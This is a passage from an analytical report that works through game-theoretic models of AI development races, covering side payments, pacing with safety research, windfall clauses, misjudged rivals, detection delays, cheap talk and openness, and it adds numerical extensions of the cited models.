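| **First accelerates** | 7, 1 | 5, 3 |

The first country accelerates no matter what the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it knows the first won't, so it accelerates too. Their payoffs are 5 and 3, although each would have received 6 if both had held back. Reassuring the second country wouldn't help, because its fears about the first are correct.

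A payment could help. If payoffs are in something like money, the second country can promise the first 2.5 whenever the first holds back. The first country then does better by holding back whatever the second does. It gets 8.5 instead of 7 if the second also holds back, and 5.5 instead of 5 if the second accelerates. When both hold back, the second gets 3.5 after the payment, more than the 3 it gets from the race, and has no reason to accelerate. Any payment between 2 and 3 makes joint restraint the only equilibrium. This assumes that each country knows the other's preferences and can check what the other is doing.

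### Keeping pace with safety

In these examples, when one country races alone, its rival cannot respond in time to punish it. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a game with a series of moves would be more realistic. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the source of the pacing equilibrium described earlier, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed advances faster than the threshold. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

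Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If they race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. If they keep to the speed of safety progress, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth. Slowing down against a rival that keeps racing costs more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress continues to reduce the firm's profits. Comparing these two costs with λ, the rate at which disasters strike above the threshold, gives three cases.

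| Disaster rate (λ) | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two costs | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

(If the danger grows as the firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. A disaster rate of 0.3 therefore leads to a race when safety research is slow and to pacing when it is fast. This is compatible with Stafford and colleagues' finding that safety progress can tempt states to deploy, because in their model progress makes a risky technology less dangerous to use. Here it shortens the wait until the next step is safe, and getting ahead of the threshold is as dangerous as before.

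Even when pacing is an equilibrium strategy, the firms may not slow down. If safety research is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up so much growth that the leader races forever. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so firms that care about the public would find pacing easier.

Cooperation between firms doesn't always make the world safer. Fudenberg and Koh find that when profits grow fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which two firms take turns developing past the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms cooperate by letting each other take these turns, but everyone else shares the danger.

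### Which results need similar firms?

The three cases above assume that both firms' profits respond to capability in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption in another result, for disaster rates too low to make a firm slow down alone. Two firms that both start at the threshold can pace together forever if, at every later level of capability, each prefers this to racing together. Each firm threatens to race forever if the other speeds up.

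This is a weaker requirement than in a game with a single move. The first country in the table would rather accelerate alone (7) than hold back together (6), so it breaks the agreement. If its rival could respond at once, the first country could choose only between joint restraint (6) and a joint race (5), and it would choose restraint even without the payment.

The threat of a race can't secure cooperation if one firm prefers the race. To extend the model for this report, suppose the disaster rate is constant above the threshold and g is 0.5. The first firm has α = 2 and β = 1, as before, but the second earns more from its own progress, with α = 2.5. The first prefers pacing once the disaster rate reaches 0.5, and the second only once it reaches 0.75. At a rate of 0.6, the second firm would rather have both firms race, so threatening a race won't deter it. Whether cooperation is possible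 therefore depends on the firm more eager to race, just as the most eager actor sets the risk in Polborn's model.

Secrecy brings back the temptation to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only when a model is deployed, after a fixed lag. A firm can then speed up unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can never close, even after finding out. Pacing fails at any lag if the disaster rate is below the lower limit, and can survive any lag if the rate is above the upper limit. Between the two limits, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

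How short the lag must be depends on the firms' values as well as the danger. The figures here come from solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. One unit of time is how long the first firm would take to multiply its profits by about 7.4 if its rival stood still. Two firms like the first can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.20 units at a disaster rate of 0.7, and up to 0.61 units at a rate of 0.9. If the more eager firm replaces one of them, the limit at 0.9 falls to 0.15. Firms with different goals may therefore need to see much more of each other's work than similar firms do.

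### When developers copy one another

All these actors calculate what is best for them, whereas actors in evolutionary models copy whatever seems to work for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Those who skip precautions move faster by a factor of s, but lose everything with probability p.

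Consider a short race, in which only the final prize matters, and suppose half the developers are safe and half unsafe. A safe developer has an even chance against another safe one and no chance against an unsafe one, so it wins a quarter of its races. An unsafe developer wins three quarters and finishes s times as fast, but keeps the prize only if it avoids disaster. Safe behaviour therefore spreads if

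1/4 > (3/4) × s × (1 − p).

When s is 1.5, this requires a risk above 78%. But a population of safe developers is better off than a population of unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 33%. Between 33% and 78%, developers who copy one another end up in a race that leaves them all worse off.

Developers that copy their opponent's last move resemble actors in a trust dilemma, who hold back if others do. They hardly help in a short race, because they fall behind after one safe round against an unsafe opponent and never catch up. They do better in long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize.

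In long races, developers can even be more careful than is best for them. If an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught each round, the model's payoffs favour safe behaviour at any risk of disaster, even though developers would do better on average if they were all unsafe when that risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases. That is hard to accept as advice for AI, because the average leaves out everyone other than the developers whom a disaster might hurt.

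*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who compete with and copy only their neighbours in a network. Arranging them on a regular grid, with four neighbours each, makes little difference. But in networks where a few hubs have many more links than the rest, unsafe development becomes much rarer in short races, though regulation would still help for a range of risks.

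The hubs strongly influence other developers. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made some hubs always act safely, unsafe behaviour among the others fell sharply in short races. In long races, making the largest hub safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when that hub was one developer in a thousand.

This works because a hub takes part in more races and so earns more in total, which makes its neighbours want to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of unequal networks almost disappeared. A safe hub must therefore be both well connected and visibly successful.

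The finding is more hopeful than Polborn's model, in which a single reckless developer can undo everyone else's caution. But only a handful of companies compete at the frontier of AI, and they may not copy one another as readily as the developers in these networks do. The modeled developers also all want the same thing and differ only in their habits and positions. A company that races to beat a hated rival won't necessarily become careful just because a careful company is making money.

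### Sharing the prize

Actors that can't change their values may still be able to reduce the stakes of their competition. Under a **windfall clause**, developers promise to give good causes a share of any enormous profits they make from AI. A firm values the donated share equally whoever wins, so firms compete only for the rest. In the earlier example from Bova and colleagues, such a pledge made the leader safer.

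Let τ be the share that the winner gives away, and let w be how bad a firm considers the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

and reduces the value of winning by a fraction τw.

In the earlier example, the leader is 0.5 ahead, enmity is 1 and w is 0.4. Pledging half the prize increases the leader's safety and raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.64. Its payoff is highest, at 0.75, when it pledges 62.5%, the smallest pledge that allows complete safety. The leader gains even though it promises away most of its winnings, because it becomes much more likely to have any winnings at all.

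Bova and colleagues show that the other firms gain from a clause whenever the leader does, so the leader is the one to persuade. It will refuse if it is already far enough ahead to be completely safe, or if it dislikes the causes too much (w above 0.67 in this example).

Firms can also sign before anyone knows who will lead. They would then pledge even the whole prize as long as w is below one minus the payoff they expect from the race. For two firms and a highest possible capability (µ) of 2, this limit is 0.42 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.71 at an enmity of 1. Firms are therefore more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. To keep firms from leaving the sacrifice to others, Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

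But these results again assume that the firms have the same values. In an extension worked out for this report, the leader and the laggard each have their own w. The laggard's view of the causes then determines how much safer the leader can be, while the leader's view determines how much the leader loses by pledging. Suppose the firms in the example pledge half the prize, and one of them has a w of 0.9 instead of 0.4. Whichever firm has the higher w, the leader's payoff is 0.44, less than the 0.5 it gets without a clause, so it won't sign unless the causes appeal to both firms.

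The laggard may now need persuading too. Suppose it barely minds losing (an enmity of 0.2) but detests the causes (a w of 0.9), while the leader is 0.1 ahead and likes the causes as much as its own profits. Pledging half the prize raises the leader's payoff from 0.50 to 0.55 but cuts the laggard's from 0.40 to 0.25, so the laggard would rather the leader kept the money.

The winner also might not pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

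### What is an agreement worth to each side?

Two labs with the same goals may still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the same agreement is then worth more to the lab that sees more danger. Gan estimates the benefit of a common rule that limits the share of computing power three labs spend on capability research. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the best rule lowers that chance to 5.8%, a reduction of 69 percentage points. If the chance is 25%, the best rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points.

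Gan runs these as two separate cases, each with labs that agree about the risk. The table extends them to two labs that disagree, one believing the 75% figure and the other the 25% figure. It shows how each would judge the other's favourite rule. (Gan's lower-risk case amounts to reducing all the danger by about four fifths, which makes the comparison possible.)

| Computing power for capability research | Time from automated engineering to AI that outdoes scientists | Risk, according to the worried lab | Risk, according to the less worried lab |
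|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (race) | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| 0.72% | 48 months | 17% | 3.8% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 1.2% |

The less worried lab agrees that the stricter rule is safer, but it doesn't think a 2.6-point reduction in risk is worth waiting another 21 months. Still, both labs prefer either rule to the race. The looser rule gains the worried lab 50% of what an immediate and safe finish would be worth, and the less worried lab 14%. The stricter rule gains them 55% and 11%.

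The labs should therefore be able to agree on a rule, but they won't be equally keen. The less worried lab would refuse if monitoring, lost revenue and the risk of cheating by others reduced its stake by more than about 14%, while the worried lab would accept several times that loss. The less worried lab can use this to bargain for the looser rule. Many people would put the danger lower still. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate is 5% to 10%, though the surveys asked a broader question than the risk of a full-speed race. His model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the risk of a full-speed race is below about 12%.

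Agreeing on a rule's value isn't enough, because once the rule is in place, every lab would gain by secretly speeding up again. One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If the worried lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

Labs that can't agree on a speed may find it easier to agree on precautions. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. If the accord led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs in the model would race even faster, using the remaining 75% for capability research, but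 the risk would still fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also agreed on a common limit on capability research, the risk would fall to about 4%.

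## What happens when actors misjudge each other?

The agreements in the last section depend on each side knowing what the other wants and can do. Real developers have to guess, and they may be wrong about a rival's capability, safety competence or willingness to stop if others did. These errors have different effects.

It also matters whether an actor knows that it is guessing. An honestly uncertain actor gives each of several possibilities about the right probability and allows for all of them, while an actor with a mistaken belief is sure of something false. The private-information race includes only honest uncertainty.

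### Misjudging the gap

In one example of Armstrong and colleagues' public-information race, the capability gap is 0.2 and both actors have an enmity of 0.5. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it expects to win. The laggard sees this choice and either undercuts it or accepts defeat. If both know the gap, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the laggard does not undercut it, and the risk of disaster is 0.60.

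In the next case, the leader is wrong about the gap but the laggard isn't. The table is an extension worked out for this report. In its last column, luck matters (m = 6), and the leader chooses the safety level that would be an equilibrium if its belief about the gap were correct. Only the winner can cause a disaster.

| Gap, according to the leader | Leader's safety, no luck | Winner, no luck | Risk, no luck | Risk, luck |
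|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Leader | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.40 | Leader | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Laggard | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | Laggard | 0.40 | 0.13 |

A leader that thinks the gap is 0.10 believes it can win only with a safety level of 0.20 or lower. It wins at 0.20, but it would also have won at 0.40, so the extra risk gains it nothing.

A leader that thinks the gap is 0.25 is slightly too careful. The laggard can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.30, which makes the risk 0.70. A larger overestimate is less dangerous. If the leader thinks the gap is 0.40, it chooses a safety level of 0.80, and the laggard can win with one just under 0.60. If luck plays no part in the race, overestimating the lead raises the risk only when the leader puts the gap between 0.2 and 0.3. If luck does play a part, the risk falls steadily as the leader's estimate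 of its lead grows.

Misjudging the laggard's enmity has the same effect, because the leader's safety depends only on the gap divided by enmity. A leader that knows the gap but thinks the laggard's enmity is 0.4 also chooses a safety level of 0.50 and loses.

Thinking that a rival is closer than it is is therefore the more worrying error. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a significant lead, but only if there is clear evidence of that lead, so doubt about its rivals could keep the company from slowing down even if it were far ahead.

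The effect is different when the leader knows that it is uncertain. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and only the laggard knows which. A leader that found out would choose a safety level of 0.2 if the gap was 0.1 and 0.6 if it was 0.3, for an average risk of 0.60. A leader that treated its best guess of 0.2 as certain would choose 0.4 and lose whenever the gap was 0.1, for an average risk of 0.65. A leader that allowed for both possibilities would choose 0.6. If the gap was 0.3, it would win, and if the gap was 0.1, it would lose to a laggard with a safety level of almost 0.5, so the average risk would be 0.45.

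The uncertain leader could have guaranteed a win by choosing 0.2, but that is worth only 0.20 to it, while the gamble is worth 0.425. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance can make a race safer. However, a little uncertainty can make a race more dangerous. If the leader knows only that the gap is either 0.17 or 0.23, it guarantees a win by choosing 0.34, and the risk is 0.66.

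The laggard's mistakes about the gap matter only if the leader knows about them. Suppose the laggard thinks the gap is 0.3. If the leader doesn't know this, it sets its safety at 0.4 as usual. If it does know, it can raise its safety to 0.6 without provoking the laggard, and the risk falls to 0.40. An overconfident laggard, which thinks the gap is only 0.1, is even less dangerous. It sets its safety just under 0.9 and expects to win, but a leader that knows of the error can take every precaution and still beat it. This assumes that the laggard doesn't discover its error until the race is over. A real laggard would probably notice that it was still behind and cut its safety again.

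### What rivals can see

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on December 4, 2026 that public estimates of the computing power needed to train Claude models have typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

If Anthropic's public models took less computing power than rivals thought, then rivals underestimated how efficiently Anthropic uses computing power. They haven't necessarily overestimated its capability, because they can try those models themselves.

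A rival might conclude that it needs less hardware to catch up than it had feared. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous systems. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more.

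Even people with privileged access find a lab's progress hard to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Its rivals therefore have to judge its lead from much less evidence than METR had.

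Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publicly measure three things: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Rivals could use the first and third to help judge a lab's capability and the second to learn something about its safety competence, but they couldn't learn from any of the three whether the lab would stop if its rivals did.

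### Misjudging how safe a rival is

In the same race with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the laggard wrongly believes that the leader's precautions are only half as effective as its own. The leader doesn't know this and chooses 0.4 as before. The laggard thinks the leader's system would be 20% safe, so it values losing at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. By going just under 0.2 itself, it can win a prize that it values at almost 0.20. It does so, and the risk of disaster rises from 0.60 to 0.80. (With luck, the risk rises from 0.28 to 0.35.)

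The laggard acts out of concern for safety. It prefers its own system because it thinks the two systems are about equally dangerous, but the leader's would have been twice as safe.

If the leader knows that the laggard underrates it, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.27, the most it can take without provoking the laggard, and wins with a risk of 0.73. A bad reputation for safety therefore makes the leader less safe, even when the reputation is undeserved and the leader knows about it.

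A laggard may also overrate itself. As shown earlier, a laggard that is half as good at safety as the leader poses no danger in this race if it knows its own weakness. Suppose it thinks it is as competent as the leader. If the leader assumes the laggard knows its weakness, the leader takes every precaution. The laggard then wins with a precaution level of almost 0.8, which it thinks makes its system 80% safe. The system is actually 40% safe, so the risk is 0.60 instead of zero. If the leader knows the laggard is overconfident, it cuts its own safety to 0.4 to stay ahead, and the risk is again 0.60.

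So it doesn't help here if the leader knows about the laggard's error. Only correcting the error would help, for instance by having someone the laggard trusts test its system and report the result.

### Misjudging whether a rival would stop

The third error matters even when two actors are equally capable and equally good at safety. In Abraham and colleagues' trust dilemma with c = 3, each country gets 6 if both hold back, 3 if both accelerate, 5 if it accelerates alone and 1 if it holds back alone. A country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

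Suppose both countries would gladly hold back, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will. Both race and get 3 instead of 6. A country can also lose by trusting too much. If it holds back while the other races, it gets 1, when it could have had 3 by racing too. In this example, each country loses 3 through mistaken distrust, more than the 2 that a country loses through mistaken trust.

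A country in this game has to guess about its rival once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can wait to see what a rival does. Being able to wait both helps and tempts them.

As described earlier, each of the two firms races until it stops for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from what it has built, though these shrink if its rival carries on. A disaster can end both firms' profits permanently, but only while at least one firm is still racing.

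In the version with distrust, α and β are again the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits, λ is the disaster rate, and r is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh set these at 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, the firms can expect about one year of racing before a disaster. Their formulas give these values, counted in years of current profits:

- 10 if both firms stop now
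- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes
- 0.74 if one stops and its rival never does.

Each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each knows that the other is rational and would immediately notice if it stopped, either firm can stop and its rival will follow.

### When news travels slowly

Suppose instead that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The detection rate ω is one divided by the average delay, so a rate of 2 per year means an average delay of six months. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses ground, and its rival may still cause a disaster.

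With an average delay of a year, stopping first is worth 4.7 against a rational rival that races until the news arrives, which is far better than racing for ever. But a firm expects 6.9 if its rival stops first and it races on until it finds out. Each firm would therefore prefer to stop second, and the two may end up in a **war of attrition**, in which both continue a harmful fight because each hopes the other will give up.

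Fudenberg and Koh show that slow detection can make an endless race an equilibrium even between firms that know each other to be rational. With their parameters, this happens when detection takes more than 15 years on average (a rate below 1/15 per year). When detection is faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, and faster detection reduces how far they overshoot. Detection can be this slow because stopping is worth so much more than racing under these parameters that a firm will stop even if there is only a small chance its rival will copy it in time.

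### Three zones of trust

The firms become much harder to stop once they doubt each other. Suppose some firms are "crazy", meaning they never stop, and each firm knows only its own type. Trust is then the odds that a rival is rational, so trust of 0.09 means a probability of about 8%. Both firms hold the same, correct odds, so they are uncertain about each other but not mistaken.

The firms can now end the race either by stopping together at an agreed time, each relying on the other to keep its word, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows.

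A firm that is supposed to stop together with its rival may prefer to race on until it has confirmation. If the rival is crazy, waiting is worth 1.18 instead of 0.74, a gain of 0.44. If the rival is rational, waiting costs the firm 5/(ω + 0.6), because both firms could already have been safe. So the firm keeps to the agreement only if

odds × 5/(ω + 0.6) ≥ 0.44.

Faster detection makes the left side smaller. Firms lose less by waiting for confirmation, so a joint stop is harder to sustain. But faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

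When the detection delay is long enough that firms need less trust to stop together than to stop first, Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of trust. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With medium trust, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. With high trust, at least one firm would gain by stopping if the other never stopped first, so an endless race is no longer certain. When detection is fast enough, the medium range disappears.

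The next table applies their formulas to several delays. The last column shows what happens when the odds are 0.09.

| Average delay (detection rate) | Chance of a rational rival needed to stop together | Chance needed to stop first | Result at odds of 0.09 (8.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months (0.3) | 7.3% | 26% | Joint stop or endless race |
| 20 months (0.6) | 9.5% | 15% | Endless race |
| 12 months (1) | 12% | 11% | Endless race |
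| 4 months (3) | 24% | 6.8% | Stopping first can pay |

At odds of 0.09, the joint stop breaks down when the detection rate reaches about 0.43 per year, an average delay of 28 months. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a rate of about 1.79 per year, an average delay of just under seven months. At delays between these two, the firms won't stop together and neither gains by stopping first. If a government paid for better monitoring and cut the delay from 40 months to 12, a race that might have stopped would certainly continue.

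Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms in this zone race forever. The limit is the square of (odds needed to stop first)/(actual odds), where the odds are those each firm gives the other of being rational. Greater trust therefore lowers the limit. With a four-month delay, it is 66% at odds of 0.09 and 0.5% at even odds. But even when one firm stops first and its rational rival races only until it finds out, there is a 25% chance that disaster strikes before then.

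### How much does the distrust cost?

If the odds of 0.09 are right, distrust does little harm in this example. Both firms are rational only 0.7% of the time, and in every other case at least one firm would have raced until disaster struck anyway. Distrust does serious harm mainly if it is mistaken, and two rational firms race to disaster because each is almost sure that the other is irrational.

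The thresholds are this low because racing in the example is very likely to end in disaster. With a disaster rate of 0.6, a discount rate of 0.3 and a delay of a year, a firm must be 58% sure that its rival also wants to stop before it will stop first, instead of 11%. If firms correctly put that chance at 50%, they will race, and in a quarter of these races both firms will have wanted to stop.

A "crazy" firm may also be rational. With the original parameters, any firm whose own progress raised its profits at a rate above 1, the disaster rate, would choose to continue even after its rival had stopped. The rival could not tell whether such a firm was irrational or had different goals, and would have no reason to care.

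Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same degree of trust. This report also extends their model to firms whose trust differs. Both firms must trust each other enough to stop together, so whether a joint stop is possible depends on the more suspicious firm. If one firm stops first, only its own trust matters. When news of the stop takes four months to arrive, a firm that gives its rival odds of 0.09 of being rational will stop first, even if the rival thinks it is almost certainly crazy. A rational rival keeps racing until the news arrives and then stops too, because it no longer has to trust anyone. The more trusting firm can therefore end the race if the other really would follow, whereas in most of the earlier models the more hostile or more eager actor set the level of risk.

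The model also assumes that all danger ends when both firms stop. In a July 2026 draft, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that persists at whatever level the firms have reached. A firm then stops only when the gain from further progress is smaller than the growth of the danger divided by (r + λ), where λ is the existing danger. Suppose progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3, the danger grows by 0.1 a year and r is 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and the firm stops. If λ is 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the firm keeps racing, because it has less left to lose. A firm that wrongly believed the world was already in great danger would therefore race for longer.

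### How a small fear spreads between states

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms are either rational or crazy, and a small chance of meeting a crazy firm does little harm. An older theory about arms races reaches a more alarming conclusion.

A state that arms only to defend itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. Political scientists call this the **security dilemma**. In the 1970s, Robert Jervis described it as a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, and blamed the resulting spiral on irrationality. Andrew Kydd later added uncertainty about motives. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes his 1997 model as having "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. In this model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

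Baliga and Sjöström show that this reassuring result depends on having only two types of state. In their model, each state's cost of building new weapons can take any value in a range, and only that state knows its cost. The cost includes political and moral reluctance, so a state with a low cost is aggressive.

Here is an example with numbers chosen for this report. Falling behind a rival that arms costs a state 10, and getting ahead of one that doesn't is worth 0.09. The cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it arms when its own cost is below

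0.09 × (1 − p) + 10p.

The 1% of states with a cost below 0.09 arm whatever they expect. The other 99% would prefer that nobody armed.

But if 1% of states are certain to arm, then any state with a cost below 0.19 should arm too, in case it meets one. That brings the share to 2.1%. States with slightly higher costs then arm in case they meet one of this 2.1%, which raises the share to 3.3%, and so on. After ten rounds of this reasoning 16% arm, after twenty 58%, and after about 25 everyone does. This can happen without any state making a mistake. Each state knows that its rival is almost certainly peaceful, but also that its rival is reasoning about it in the same way.

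The fear spreads because there are always more states just a little less aggressive than the ones already arming. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone must arm if

(share of states with a cost below c) × (cost of falling behind) ≥ c, for every possible c.

Suppose low costs are rarer, so that the share of states with a cost below c is (c/9)², and getting ahead is worth 0.9. The share of openly hostile states is still 1%, but fear can now stop spreading when about 1.3% of states are arming, because fewer other states are close to joining the hostile ones.

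If AI developers also come in many degrees of eagerness, Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has only two types, may understate how hard distrust is to manage. A lab might be fairly sure that its rival isn't reckless and still worry that the rival will race because it fears the lab. A state in Baliga and Sjöström's model has to decide before it sees anything, so a lab that can wait and observe its rival could limit this spiral of fear.

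Baliga and Sjöström note that the spiral also cannot start if everyone knows one state's preferences. In the example with 1% hostile states, a state whose cost is known to be above 0.19 can hold back, because the risk of meeting a hostile rival is too small to justify arming. Its rival knows this and can hold back too, unless it is hostile. About 98% of states could prevent the spiral this way, but only if others could verify their preferences, and an aggressive state would have an incentive to fake them.

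### When talk helps

Every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even an aggressive state would like to claim that it is peaceful. Economists call statements that bind nobody and have no direct consequences for the speaker **cheap talk**, and here one would expect a rival to learn nothing from it.

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which it isn't. Each state first announces that it is a dove or a hawk, and then decides whether to arm. The announcements work because states want different things from them:

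- The most aggressive states say "dove" and then arm, hoping to catch their rivals unprepared.
- The large peaceful majority also says "dove", and holds back if the rival does the same.
- States in between say "hawk".

The states in between have a reason to say they are hawks, odd as that seems. They care most about matching what their rival does, because they don't want to be caught unarmed but would rather not arm for nothing, and a state that says "hawk" can predict what its rival will do. If both say it, each knows that the other is tough but would hold back if it could be sure of its rival, and neither arms. If only one says it, both arm.

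The hawks' honesty also protects the doves. Once the hawks have identified themselves, a gap separates the most aggressive states from the peaceful ones, so fear no longer spreads from one state to the next. A dove may still meet a liar, but it finds that risk worth taking.

When solved for the example with 1% hostile states, their conditions give 19% liars, 4% hawks and 77% sincere doves. Every state would arm without talk, but with it neither state arms 59% of the time, one arms alone 30% of the time and both arm 11% of the time. If only 0.16% of states are hostile, neither arms 78% of the time, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure approaches 100% as hostile states become rarer. Talk doesn't guarantee peace, though, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody listens.

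*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives a different reason why talk helps. A state that comes to see another as hostile may form new alliances, build weapons or strike first. Because of these possible responses, even a statement that carries no penalty in itself can change what others believe about an adversary's intentions.

Third parties can also use talk to make a conflict worse. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström study how a third party can manipulate a conflict between two decision makers who don't know each other's type.

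Both uses of talk assume that most actors would hold back if they trusted each other. Baliga and Sjöström say that communication does not help when each side would rather strike even if the other held back, and that a large advantage from going first tends to create this situation. If AI developers think that the winner takes everything, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would respond to a rival's sincere statement that it wants to stop by trying to overtake it.

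### Britain's two bets on Germany

Baliga and Sjöström use two attempts by Britain and Germany to limit their navies as examples. In 1912 Britain hoped friendly talks would avert a race in Dreadnought battleships, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany took a hard line, and the race went on. Many historians have blamed the arms race before the First World War on mutual distrust rather than on either side's desire to fight.

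Germany seemed more accommodating in 1935, when it signed an accord that limited its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British worried that they couldn't tell how strong Hitler's forces were, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler had no intention of keeping to such treaties. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted of "leaving the enemy in the dark concerning Germany's real goals".

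Britain was uncertain about Germany's capability and wrong about its willingness to stop. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, Hitler was an insincere dove, a kind of rival that a sincere dove knows it may meet. The bad result doesn't by itself prove that trusting him was foolish, since a policy of never trusting anyone would have failed against a Germany that did want to stop. But the treaty gave Britain little protection if Hitler was insincere. His promise was cheap talk, and the treaty itself imposed no penalty when he later broke it.

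## Does openness make the race safer?

Many of the mistakes in the last section would disappear if competitors could show each other the truth, but the effect of openness depends on what a developer shares. Showing how capable it is changes what rivals believe about the gap between them, while sharing the technology changes the gap itself. Showing what it intends to do changes what rivals believe about its values. Warning about a danger it has found helps people protect themselves, but may also reveal how far the developer has got.

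### Sharing the technology

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects openness about code and science to do mostly good in the short and medium term, because more people can use what already exists. He worries about the final stages of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, and the leader loses the slack it needs for safety. It may need six months to build and test controls once the system works, or the safe version may run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept either, but one with close rivals would lose its lead by doing so.

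A leader that gives away some of its advantage is in the public-information race with a smaller lead. In the example with a gap of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and no luck, giving away half the advantage raises the risk of disaster from 0.60 to 0.80, and giving away all of it makes disaster certain. Luck makes this effect much smaller. With a decisiveness (m) of 6, giving away the whole advantage raises the risk only from 0.28 to 0.33.

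Sharing may also change how much the competitors mind losing. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to put speed before safety. In the example with luck, a small change in attitude is enough. If sharing everything lowers both labs' enmity from 0.5 to less than about 0.46, the risk ends up lower than before. (These figures are extensions worked here.)

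But the labs have to believe the sharing will continue. Bostrom considers a developer that stays open while advanced AI is far off and stops sharing near the end. This would avoid most of the danger of a tight race, but because the developer can reverse its policy, early openness is not a credible promise to share the final prize.

Openness about technology also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of OpenAI's founding aims. Bostrom grants this, but thinks a larger number of powerful actors would find it harder to coordinate, for instance to prevent the use of a cheap and devastating weapon. How much each point matters depends on whether one fears tyranny or extinction more, as in the earlier comparison of three possible winners.

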